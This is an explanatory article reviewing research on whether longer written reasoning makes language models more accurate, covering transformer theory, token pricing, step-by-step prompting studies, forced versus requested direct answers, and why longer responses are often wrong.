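# Does longer written reasoning make language models more accurate? Token cost and accuracy in free-form and structured methods

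## What is being compared, and how cost is counted

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to models bill by the token, so longer responses cost more. Much of the length is reasoning. A model can write out intermediate steps before its final answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it can answer directly. Whether the extra text improves accuracy enough to justify its price depends on the task and the model. Developers have also tried moving part of the work out of free text and into code, fixed formats and programs that keep records.

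### Why written steps can help

Nearly all large language models are built on the transformer, a network with a fixed stack of layers. The model turns each token in the text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. The model produces one new token from the last position, appends it to the text, and runs again. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write this loop as a recursion. If F(w) is the token the model produces after the text w, then the text after i steps is wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ · F(wᵢ₋₁), where w₀ is the prompt and the dot means joining.

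A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single run can do only a limited number of operations in sequence, however hard the question is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalize this limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The network's depth bounds the number of serial computations when there are no written steps, but writing T intermediate tokens can raise that number to T. They trained transformers on tasks where each step needs the result of the one before, such as working out where a series of shuffles leaves a set of objects. Without a chain of thought, the models needed a very deep network or failed outright, but with one they succeeded once the depth passed a small threshold. A single layer was enough for parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd), where a model can take in all the digits at once.

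The other advantage is memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state that later steps can reuse, as with a written subtotal. They found that a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number that grows in proportion to the length adds real power on sequential problems. These results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable internal settings. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to connect such theorems to the behaviour of trained models.

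These advantages lead to rival explanations of why a chain of thought helps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tests these explanations by comparing shorter and longer versions of the same solution. According to the semantic-trace hypothesis, the chain helps because the model uses the facts, operations and intermediate values written in it to answer. According to the forward-pass-computation hypothesis, the benefit comes mainly from the additional runs through the network before the model must commit to an answer, and the wording matters much less.

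The hypotheses' predictions differ most for filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, that replace the written reasoning. Filler should help at least somewhat if written reasoning improves accuracy by giving the model more computation, but not if the improvement comes from the content of the reasoning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a dot carries no result forward to the next dot, so filler gives the model more parallel computation but not the longer sequence of dependent steps that written reasoning allows. If dots fail to improve accuracy, that is therefore evidence against only part of the computation hypothesis.

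### From worked examples to effort settings

Researchers were already training models to write intermediate steps in 2017. In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this training was unnecessary. They put eight worked examples into the prompt before a new question, each with a question, a written solution and an answer. The comparison prompt left out the written solutions. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) went from 17.9% to 56.9% correct, and OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion went from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models did not benefit. The GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Wei and colleagues found that smaller models tended to write fluent but illogical chains. A simpler variant from the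 same year, which Li and colleagues credit to Kojima and colleagues, uses no worked examples and just instructs the model to think step by step.

Wei and colleagues also prompted LaMDA, another Google model, to write as many dots as the required equation had characters. Its GSM8K accuracy was 6.4%, compared with 6.5% for direct answers and 14.3% for a chain of thought, which seems to count against the computation hypothesis. Pfau and colleagues later trained a small transformer to use dots when deciding whether any three items in a list sum to zero. It reached 100% accuracy with dots on problems it could not solve without them. Because the model needed very specific training, the result shows what the architecture permits but is little evidence of what an ordinary commercial model does.

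In 2022, the person writing the prompt had to ask for the reasoning steps. Reasoning models, which OpenAI began selling in 2024 with o1, are trained to produce a long chain of thought without being asked. Most now have a setting for how much they reason. OpenAI's developer guide lists "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", though each model accepts only some of these, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". Within a setting, the models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Users of these models can often choose only between less and more reasoning, since they may not be able to turn it off entirely.

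### Free text and four kinds of structure

Asking for steps is a prompt-only method because it changes only the instructions, and the model still does all the work in its own text. The reasoning is usually free-form, meaning the model chooses the form, order and length of its chain of thought. In a structured method, something outside the free text fixes the format, holds the current state, does the calculation or orders the steps. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, draw a similar line between reasoning, which proposes the next step, and process control, which constrains, checks and revises what the model proposes. Their survey sorts methods into five categories, including search and the handling of uncertainty, but four broader categories are enough for comparing costs.

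Wei and colleagues illustrate chain-of-thought prompting with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. They show a direct answer of 27, which is wrong, and a chain of thought that reaches the correct answer, 9. Under each arrangement, a model could work the same problem as follows.

| Method | What the model writes | What happens outside its free text |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | They had 23 and used 20, which leaves 3. With 6 more they have 9. | Nothing |
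| Fixed output format | start: 23, used: 20, bought: 6, answer: 9 | A specification demands these four fields, each with a whole number |
| State kept by a program | remove 20, then add 6 | A program holds the count, changes it from 23 to 3 to 9, and returns it |
| Calculation done by a tool | 23 − 20 + 6 | A code interpreter evaluates the expression and returns 9 |
| Fixed sequence of model calls | First call: a plan to subtract, then add. Second call: the working and the answer. Third call: a check of the answer | A program makes the calls in order and passes each result to the next |

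The specification of fields is called a schema. A developer can enforce it by constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format at each step of generation. The running count is a ledger, a record of facts or current state, and the request to the code interpreter is a tool call. A model can also write its own ledger or follow an instruction to plan before answering. Both are prompt-only, since nothing outside the model's own text holds the record or enforces the order.

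Each kind of structure guards against a different mistake. The schema guarantees only the format of the output, so it would accept the wrong answer, 27, as readily as the right one, 9. A program that stores the count will keep it accurately, but will still add 20 if the model misreads the story and tells it to. An interpreter prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't correct a wrongly chosen expression. A separate checking call may repeat the error it should catch, because the same model usually does the checking. Real systems can combine these methods with each other and with free-form reasoning. For example, Wei and colleagues ran the equations in PaLM's chains of thought through Python afterwards, which raised its GSM8K score from 56.9% to 58.6%.

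### What a token costs

A bill mainly covers input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Reasoning models also write reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. OpenAI bills these as output and says a request can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. They also count toward any limit on the response, and the system truncates, or cuts off, a response that reaches its limit before it is finished. With a reasoning model, this can happen before the first visible word, so the customer pays but gets no answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying such a model.

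Output tokens take more time and energy than input tokens because the model processes them differently. As *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains in its background material, the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass, then writes one token at a time, running the full network for each. At every step the hardware must also reread the stored record of all the text so far, which grows with each token. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), which analyzes models that handle images and text on small devices, reports that one more output token takes at least ten times as long as one more input token. The gap in energy can be far larger. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports a ratio of about 850 to 1 for short inputs on an efficient serving system.

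The gap is much smaller in prices. OpenAI's *Pricing* for September 2026 lists GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so output costs six times as much as input. Output costs five times as much on GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same ratio, at $8 and $40. The ratio is eight on GPT-5 and three on the old GPT-3.5 Turbo.

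The ratio gives a way to put both kinds of token on one scale. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, use it to set budgets in a study of financial question-answering. The formula is:

output-equivalent tokens = output tokens + (input price ÷ output price) × input tokens

If an input token costs one sixth as much as an output token, a request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens counts as 500 + 3,000/6 = 1,000 output tokens. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, the request costs $0.0045, half for input and half for output.

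The weighting matters most for structured methods, which tend to read a lot and write little. For a 1,500-token document, one call that reads it and writes 900 tokens comes to 1,150 output-equivalent tokens. Three calls that each reread the document and write a total of 400 tokens also come to 1,150, although the raw totals are 2,400 and 4,900. A raw count would make the three calls look twice as expensive as the single call, and counting only output would make them look less than half as expensive. Counting only output is reasonable when the methods have similar prompts, and *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) does so partly for this reason.

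Providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. On GPT-5.4 mini the cached price is a tenth of the normal one, so the request worth 1,000 output-equivalent tokens would count as only 550 if all of its input came from the cache. Tools also add input, and Anthropic bills for both their descriptions and the results they return. The scale measures money on one model at one price list, so comparisons between models must be made in dollars. It does not measure waiting time or energy.

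### Three ways to weigh accuracy against tokens

Suppose a short method answers 70% of questions correctly using 200 tokens per question, and a long method answers 72% correctly using 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly common.

One measure is accuracy at a fixed token budget, the number of tokens a model may use on a task. With 1,000 tokens per question, the long method is 2 points more accurate than the short one. With 500, many of the long method's answers would be cut off, and if that lowered its accuracy to 45%, the short method would lead by 25 points. Even the comparison at 1,000 tokens may be unfair, because the short method leaves 800 of them unused. It could instead answer each question five times and take the most common answer. If that raised its accuracy to 73%, it would outperform the long method at the same budget.

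Extra tokens per extra point is the number of added tokens divided by the gain in accuracy: (1,000 − 200) / (72 − 70) = 400 tokens on every question for each point gained. Over 100 questions, that is 80,000 more tokens for two more correct answers, or 40,000 tokens per additional correct answer. If all of them are output tokens, they cost 18 cents on GPT-5.4 mini and $2 on GPT-6 Astra, which is negligible for a legal question but far too much for sorting spam. The measure is unreliable here because the accuracy gain is uncertain. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the whole gain. If the true gain were 4 points, the result would be 200 tokens per point, and if it were zero, the ratio would be undefined.

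Tokens per correct answer is the average number of tokens used per answer divided by the share of answers that are right. The short method needs 200 / 0.70, or about 286 tokens, and the long one 1,000 / 0.72, or about 1,389. This measure favours methods that use few tokens, because it counts the tokens spent on a wrong answer but not the answer's other consequences. A method that spent 20 tokens and was right 10% of the time would need only 200 per correct answer and would rank ahead of both. That ranking makes sense where a program can recognise and discard wrong answers with almost no effort, as when code must pass a reliable set of tests. It is badly misleading where a person has to act on whatever answer the method gives.

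## Asking a model to think step by step: how much accuracy it still adds

The simplest way to make a model write out more reasoning is to ask for it. In 2022, eight worked examples more than tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K, and "Let's think step by step" soon became a standard line in prompts. Recent studies of the same request find much smaller gains, often a few percentage points and sometimes none. Many models now reason even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so for the most part these smaller gains are not evidence that written reasoning has stopped helping.

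### Eight models from 2025 on graduate-level science

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Five were non-reasoning models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and three were reasoning models (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Newer models have since superseded all eight, so the figures describe the models available in mid-2025.

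In the direct condition, the prompt included an instruction to answer without any explanation or thinking. In the other main condition, it included the instruction "Think step by step." Each model answered every question 25 times per condition, because a model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Because each question was run 25 times, success can be measured in several ways. The average is the share of all answers that were correct. The stricter scores count the questions that the model answered correctly in all 25 runs, in at least 90% of them (23 runs), or in at least 51% (13 runs).

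Asking the ordinary models to think step by step raised their average accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.7. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly all 25 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1 points, or 20 of the 198 questions, and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models did significantly worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, or 34 questions.

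A model's average accuracy can rise even as the number of questions it always gets right falls. Suppose a model answering directly gets an easy question right in all 25 runs and a hard one in 5. With a chain of thought, it gets the easy question right 23 times and the hard one 15 times. Its average over the two rises from 60% to 76%, but the number of questions it always gets right falls from one to zero. Meincke and colleagues explain their results by saying that reasoning helped on difficult questions but also made answers more variable, which caused occasional errors on easy ones. Someone who asks each question once should care about the average. The loss of consistency matters more to a company that needs the same routine question answered correctly every time.

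Reasoning models gained little accuracy from being asked to think step by step. The request raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. Few of the stricter scores changed, although Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.1 points when all 25 runs had to be correct. With the request, responses took 35% to 600% longer (5 to 15 seconds) on non-reasoning models and 20% to 80% longer (10 to 20 seconds) on reasoning models.

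In a third condition, the researchers sent the questions with no instruction about reasoning and no required answer format, and in most cases the models wrote a short chain of thought anyway. According to the abstract of the full report, *Prompting Science Report 2*, asking such models to reason had little effect. The gain of 13.5 points comes from a comparison with a prompt that forbids reasoning, which few people would write. Someone who had pasted in only the question would have gained less by adding an instruction to think step by step.

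### Where the request still adds something

*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), a larger test, compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, using the same questions and scoring for each. For eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families with no reasoning mode in use, a step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy from 48.27% to 52.68%. Four more elaborate prompts, such as one that asks for a plan first and one that has the model invent similar problems, raised it by 3.92 to 4.69 points. The differences among these five prompts were not significant. For four open-weight models with reasoning switched on, the step-by-step prompt made no measurable difference to accuracy, which was 70.84% without it and 70.69% with it.

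Measuring differences this small requires careful scoring. When a prompt asks for similar problems, the model writes an answer in the required format for each problem it invents and another for the real question. Preet and colleagues scored the last answer. Scoring the first would have changed that technique's result by more than 30 points, several times the effect they were measuring.

An average over ten mixed datasets can also hide larger gains on some of them. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found large benefits from chain of thought mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, answering directly was almost as accurate as using a chain of thought unless the question or the response contained an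 equals sign.

Even on arithmetic, the gain depends on how a model responds without instructions. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small, older models on GSM8K problems, first with no instruction and then with "Let's think step by step." The instruction raised accuracy from 67.3% to 81.4% for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral-7B, which its developer trained for mathematical reasoning.

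One of their examples shows the difference. A person has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 9 × 2/3 + 15 × 3/5 = 15 litres of water. Mathstral worked through the steps and then gave 15. Llama opened with "16 liters", reached 15 in its explanation, and then returned to 16. It wrote plenty of text, but only after giving an answer. For a model that tends to answer first, the instruction can move the working before the answer, so that it can influence the result.

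Worked examples greatly improved PaLM's accuracy, but they now make some models less accurate. With up to 16 solved problems from the GSM8K training set in the prompt, Mathstral never exceeded 74.2%, almost 10 points below its score with no examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating somebody else's style distracts the model from the problem. A further test supports this explanation, because Mathstral scored up to 83.6%, about the same as with no examples, when the examples were solutions it had written itself.

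### Requesting a direct answer and forcing one

The gain from chain-of-thought is its accuracy minus the accuracy of direct answers, so it depends on both. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model was free to write out its reasoning before answering. If it did, both of the answers being compared came after written reasoning.

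Ariel and colleagues therefore measured direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, they prompt the model for the final answer alone but don't restrict what it writes. For a forced answer, they start the model's reply with the opening of the answer, so that the next words must be the answer itself, and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens.

One of their questions is what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When a Qwen model was asked, but not forced, to give only the answer, it first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and took 84 tokens to reach 3/2. When forced, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because the answer should be only the multiplier. With a chain of thought, it reached 3/2 again in 218 tokens. On this question, chain-of-thought prompting was more accurate than forcing a bare answer but no more accurate than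 requesting one.

The main panel consisted of 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The models answered questions from GSM8K, the 398 questions with numeric answers in MATH-500 (competition mathematics), and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks of logic and language). The researchers set aside a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers averaged each gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates to limit the effect of any one prompt's wording.

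A requested answer counts as long if it runs past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and w is the share of a model's requested answers that are long. The panel's average w was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Sterner wording reduced long answers only somewhat. The models still gave them a third of the time when told not to show any working "under any circumstances".

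A long answer may just restate the question without any reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used another language model to check 2,525 of the requested answers for reasoning steps. It detected at least one in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short answers. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons when asked not to.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same habit in larger models, and found that it depends on the kind of question. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning modes off or at the minimum. The visible text contained an explicit inference in 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and almost 100% of responses to open-ended mathematics. Adding an instruction to answer without any reasoning cut the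 multiple-choice figure to 5%, but the mathematics figure only to 62%. The Wharton team used multiple-choice questions and a similarly strict instruction, so their ordinary models may have mostly answered without reasoning, which would help explain gains above 10 points. Such an instruction does not switch off the hidden reasoning of a model like o3-mini.

### One model, two gains

The most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship from Alibaba, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions, it scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting than when asked for a bare answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give one. The 16.0-point gain suggests that the model depends heavily on written steps. The 2.7-point gain alone would make the extra tokens seem hardly worthwhile, but the model gave long answers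 to 79% of the requests for a bare answer, and every long answer that the judging model sampled contained a reasoning step.

A short calculation connects the two gains. Let C be the model's accuracy with a chain of thought and F its accuracy when forced. Assume that its long requested answers are as accurate as a chain of thought and that its short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Its requested accuracy is then

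R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

and the gain over the requested answer is

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

The gain in the requested comparison should equal the forced gain multiplied by 1 − w. For Qwen4-Max, that is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9), so long answers account for most of the gap between the forced and requested gains.

A smaller run, with 100 questions per benchmark, shows how the gap varies by task:

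| Benchmark | Long requested answers (w) | Requested accuracy | Forced accuracy | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Forced gain × (1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

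(For HotpotQA, w counts answers longer than 64 tokens, because some of its answers are long names. Some gains differ by 0.1 from the accuracies shown because of rounding.)

The assumptions behind the formula hold only roughly. Across the panel on MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chains of thought on the same questions. The long answers therefore closed about 70% of the gap between forced answers and chains of thought. Rewording the request gives better evidence that the reasoning is responsible for the gain. Ariel and colleagues tried four versions of the sentence that asks for a bare answer, and some versions led to more reasoning than others. In every model whose w changed by at least 20 percentage points (13 on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500), requested accuracy rose with w, while forced accuracy stayed flat.

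### Which models gain most

Models differ in how often they reason when asked not to, so switching the baseline from forced to requested answers shrinks their gains by different proportions and can change their order. For example, if one model gains 40 points over its forced answers and has a w of 80%, and another gains 20 points and has a w of 0%, the first has the larger gain. Over requested answers, by the formula, the first gains only 8 points and the second still gains 20.

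Reversals like this were common. The 29 models make 406 pairs, and switching the baseline changed which model gained more in 83 pairs on GSM8K and 84 on MATH-500, about one in five. On BIG-Bench Hard, where one model dropped out, 68 of 378 pairs reversed. Many reversals involved large gaps. On MATH-500, the two models' gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines in 314 pairs, and 50 of those reversed. Switching to another prompt template while keeping the baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs.

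In mathematics, multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w brought the ordering closer to that of the requested gains. The number of pairs ordered differently fell from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, this adjustment helped only when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, where the two baselines disagreed on 84 of the 406 pairs and the corrected gains disagreed on 88. Answers there are often long names, so many requested answers exceeded 16 tokens without containing any reasoning, and a 64-token limit missed most of the answers that did contain reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also had a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, so small disturbances could reorder the models. Ariel and colleagues had set this benchmark aside to test their findings, which makes the failure more important. The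 correction works where length is a good sign of reasoning, as in mathematics, but there is no reason to trust it elsewhere without checking.

The baseline can change whether a technique seems to help. On GSM8K, showing models five example questions with bare answers lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when they could write freely, but raised it by 2.87 points when the answer was forced. The examples had led the models to stop reasoning, so w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Claims about model size also depend on the baseline. On MATH-500, larger models gained more than smaller ones in 7 of 8 model series when measured against requested answers, but in only 4 of 8 when measured against forced answers.

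These reversals lower accuracy if a company uses such gains to decide where to use its tokens. Suppose it has enough tokens for chain-of-thought prompting on a third of its models and asks the others for a bare answer. Picking that third by forced gains on MATH-500 would yield 13.2 points less gain per chosen model than the best possible choice. Picking by corrected gains would reduce the shortfall to 0.8 points.

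Forced answers are not a neutral standard either. One panel model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for an answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. The model hardly ever showed working in its requested answers, so starting the reply evidently changed something other than the amount of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues recommend comparing against whichever kind of answer the model will give in use, and reporting how often the requested answers were long.

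### When the instruction is redundant and the reasoning is not

A small measured gain shows only that adding the instruction to a particular prompt did little for a particular model. The model may still need the reasoning, and testing that requires removing the reasoning itself.

Lei and colleagues came close to doing so. On GSM8K and a larger set of competition problems, models still reasoned nearly every time with the reasoning mode off. The strict instruction not to reason lowered average accuracy by about 15 points from that level. On four models they also began the answer in the model's reply, as Ariel and colleagues did, and accuracy fell from 83.78% to 32.76%. Part of that loss may come from the disruption, because the scoring took the first boxed answer and ignored any later correction. On yes-or-no questions, the strict instruction removed almost all of the little visible reasoning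 there was, and accuracy stayed at around 85%, so the written steps were not needed there.

The same distinction explains why prompting reasoning models to reason adds nothing measurable. They already reason without being asked, but switching reasoning on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 in the tests by Preet and colleagues.

In other cases, the visible reasoning itself does not help. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams of places that hold counters and transitions that remove counters from some places and add them to others. A typical question is how many different arrangements of counters are reachable within a few moves, or whether the system can get stuck. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a quarter of the benchmark's 4,800 questions, with and without a request to reason in writing, at two settings of its internal reasoning.

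| Internal reasoning | Asked to reason in writing | Asked for the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Off | 25.7% | 24.2% |

Neither difference between the prompts was statistically significant. Random guessing scores about 25%. At the medium setting, the written request was probably redundant. With internal reasoning off, the request had plenty of room to improve accuracy but produced no detectable gain. Short derivations don't explain this, since some of the visible ones were at least as long as the model's internal reasoning. Koussios and colleagues read samples and found that the model often asserted how many states existed, or what the structure implied, without deriving it, and then carried the error through to its answer. This is one model on one unusual kind of task, and the data are still consistent with a gain of up to 3.75 points. But the result is evidence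 against the idea that extra runs through the network are enough to improve accuracy regardless of what the text contains.

Qwen4-Max also had its reasoning mode off, and its visible working in mathematics was almost as good as a requested chain of thought. So the gain from the instruction can be small whether visible reasoning helps a great deal or not at all. In mathematics, the lengths of the direct answers provide a quick first check. Ariel and colleagues found that counting them on 50 questions gave almost the same ranking of models by w as the full run. If most direct answers are long, the instruction is probably redundant, and only a test with the reasoning removed can show how much accuracy the tokens add.

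## The same solution in more words

Removing a model's reasoning removes both its content and its tokens, so we cannot tell from the loss of accuracy which of the two mattered. Separating them requires a short and a long version of the same solution, and such pairs are hard to produce. Comparing responses of different lengths from one model is much easier but misleading, because the longer responses are usually wrong more often, mostly for reasons other than their length.

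### Why long responses are wrong more often

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose the best move in chess positions. They rewarded only the move, not the reasoning. The model was right over 80% of the time when it reasoned for fewer than 256 tokens, but less than 30% of the time when it went past 1,024.

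In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in mathematics and science. They sampled 25 responses per question from eight model variants on three mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, sorted the responses into five groups by length, and correlated length with average accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged −0.594, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as length increased. It was negative in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting. These correlations over five group averages measure how consistently accuracy falls with length, but not the size of the drop.

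The most obvious explanation is that hard questions cause both long responses and errors. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and gets 95 right, then writes 1,500 tokens on each of 100 hard ones and gets 40 right. Its long responses are 55 points less accurate, but cutting them to 300 tokens would not make the hard questions easier. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.576 between tokens and accuracy on puzzles and attributes it to difficulty, since harder puzzles need more steps.

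In the chess study, Kim and colleagues also trained the model with a limit of 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048, and its responses settled at about 200 tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same, though it should have risen sharply if length had been causing the errors.

Question difficulty is only part of the explanation. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compared different responses to the same question and still found a strong correlation between length and correctness. Chen and colleagues drew 48 responses to each question and compared a majority vote among the shortest half with one among the longest half. Depending on the benchmark, the vote among the shortest half was more accurate by 0.1 to 4.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, and by 1.5 to 10.6 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

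Even on the same question, some attempts go better than others. In one, the model finds a workable approach immediately. Another is longer because the model makes a wrong turn and writes a thousand tokens trying to recover. Token limits strengthen the link between length and error, because a response that reaches the limit often has no proper answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found that the accuracy of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens. Among responses that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points.

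The pattern also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides responses to MATH-500 into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% among moderately short responses and drops to 44.4% in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scores 84.4% in its longest tenth, only a few points below its peak.

Zhou and colleagues avoided comparing different responses by following the same ones over time. Every 512 tokens, they made a copy of the unfinished reasoning, closed it and demanded an answer, while the original continued. Graphs of this kind usually show the accuracy of whichever responses are still running, and that group changes as responses finish. The change in accuracy between two points is therefore a sum:

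change in accuracy = change in the answers of the responses that keep running + change in which responses are running

For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy among unfinished responses fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The responses that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but those that finished early were mostly correct, and removing them from the group lowered its average by 24.4 points. Zhou and colleagues found the same two opposing effects in all eleven settings they tried, although the improvement was not statistically significant at the longest budget.

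Extra reasoning can still lower accuracy. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model continued from 379 places in its reasoning where it already had the right answer, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with most of the losses on a few problems. This is much smaller than the 50-point drops in the raw comparisons.

### Pairs that follow one plan

Wang and Reid tried to control for the difficulty of both the question and the attempt. They sampled each model many times on the same question and looked for two responses that took the same approach, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. The model wrote both without being told to be brief or thorough. They measured how much more often the longer response was right.

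The comparison depends on deciding whether two responses share a plan. A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, read each pair with the numbers masked, so that it could not simply compare answers, and labelled the pair equivalent, not equivalent or ambiguous. On GSM8K, a program first selected pairs that used the same arithmetic operations in the same order of dependence, regardless of the numbers. Solutions to MATH-500 problems are often symbolic and lack this arithmetic structure, so only the language model judged those pairs.

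Because the results depended so heavily on one judge, Wang and Reid had Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the task on 6,065 of the MATH-500 pairs, including every pair in which only one response was right. These pairs determine the result, because a pair in which both responses are right or both are wrong cannot favour either length.

They tested 25 models on MATH-500 and about 13 on GSM8K. The MATH-500 results, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

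| Models | Long minus short, first judge | Long minus short, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The middle row covers models such as Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Magistral and gpt-oss. Their long responses used at least 50% more tokens than the short ones and were half a percentage point less accurate (−0.005 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1). For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, longer responses tended to be less accurate when responses were unmatched (a correlation of −0.252), but length and accuracy had roughly no correlation once the plan was the same.

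On MATH-500, only the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, a family of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large R1 model, clearly gained from the longer version. Models that other groups had trained from the same starting model, with the same teacher and recipe, showed no gain, so Wang and Reid attributed the effect to something specific to DeepSeek's released weights. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model gained 4.6 points from the longer version, as did Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off. Mistral-7B, which is not a reasoning model, gained 7.9 points.

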